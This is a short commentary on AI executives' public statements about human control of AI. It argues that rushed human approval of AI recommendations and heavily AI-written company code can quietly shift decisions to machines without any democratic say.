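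Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies. That seems right, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by machines while their companies build systems that do more and more work without people.

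The view that Mills attributes to Anthropic employees relies on something like the normal justification thesis. It is persuasive for self-driving cars, whose safety anyone can measure and whose passengers mostly want to arrive unharmed. It is much weaker for governing, where people disagree about the goals and have reason to take part in the decision. Amodei draws roughly the same distinction between tasks and governance.

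But the distinction is hard to maintain, because much of government consists of tasks. An official who must approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If every office worked this way, AI could end up making most of a government's decisions without anyone having voted to hand them over.

AI research raises the same difficulty. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit should be. The company's filing for its stock market listing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September.

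In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because "no one voted for this". The objection applies to OpenAI and Meta as much as to Anthropic. The public has had little say in whether companies should build such systems at all, even if the companies promise that people will keep control.
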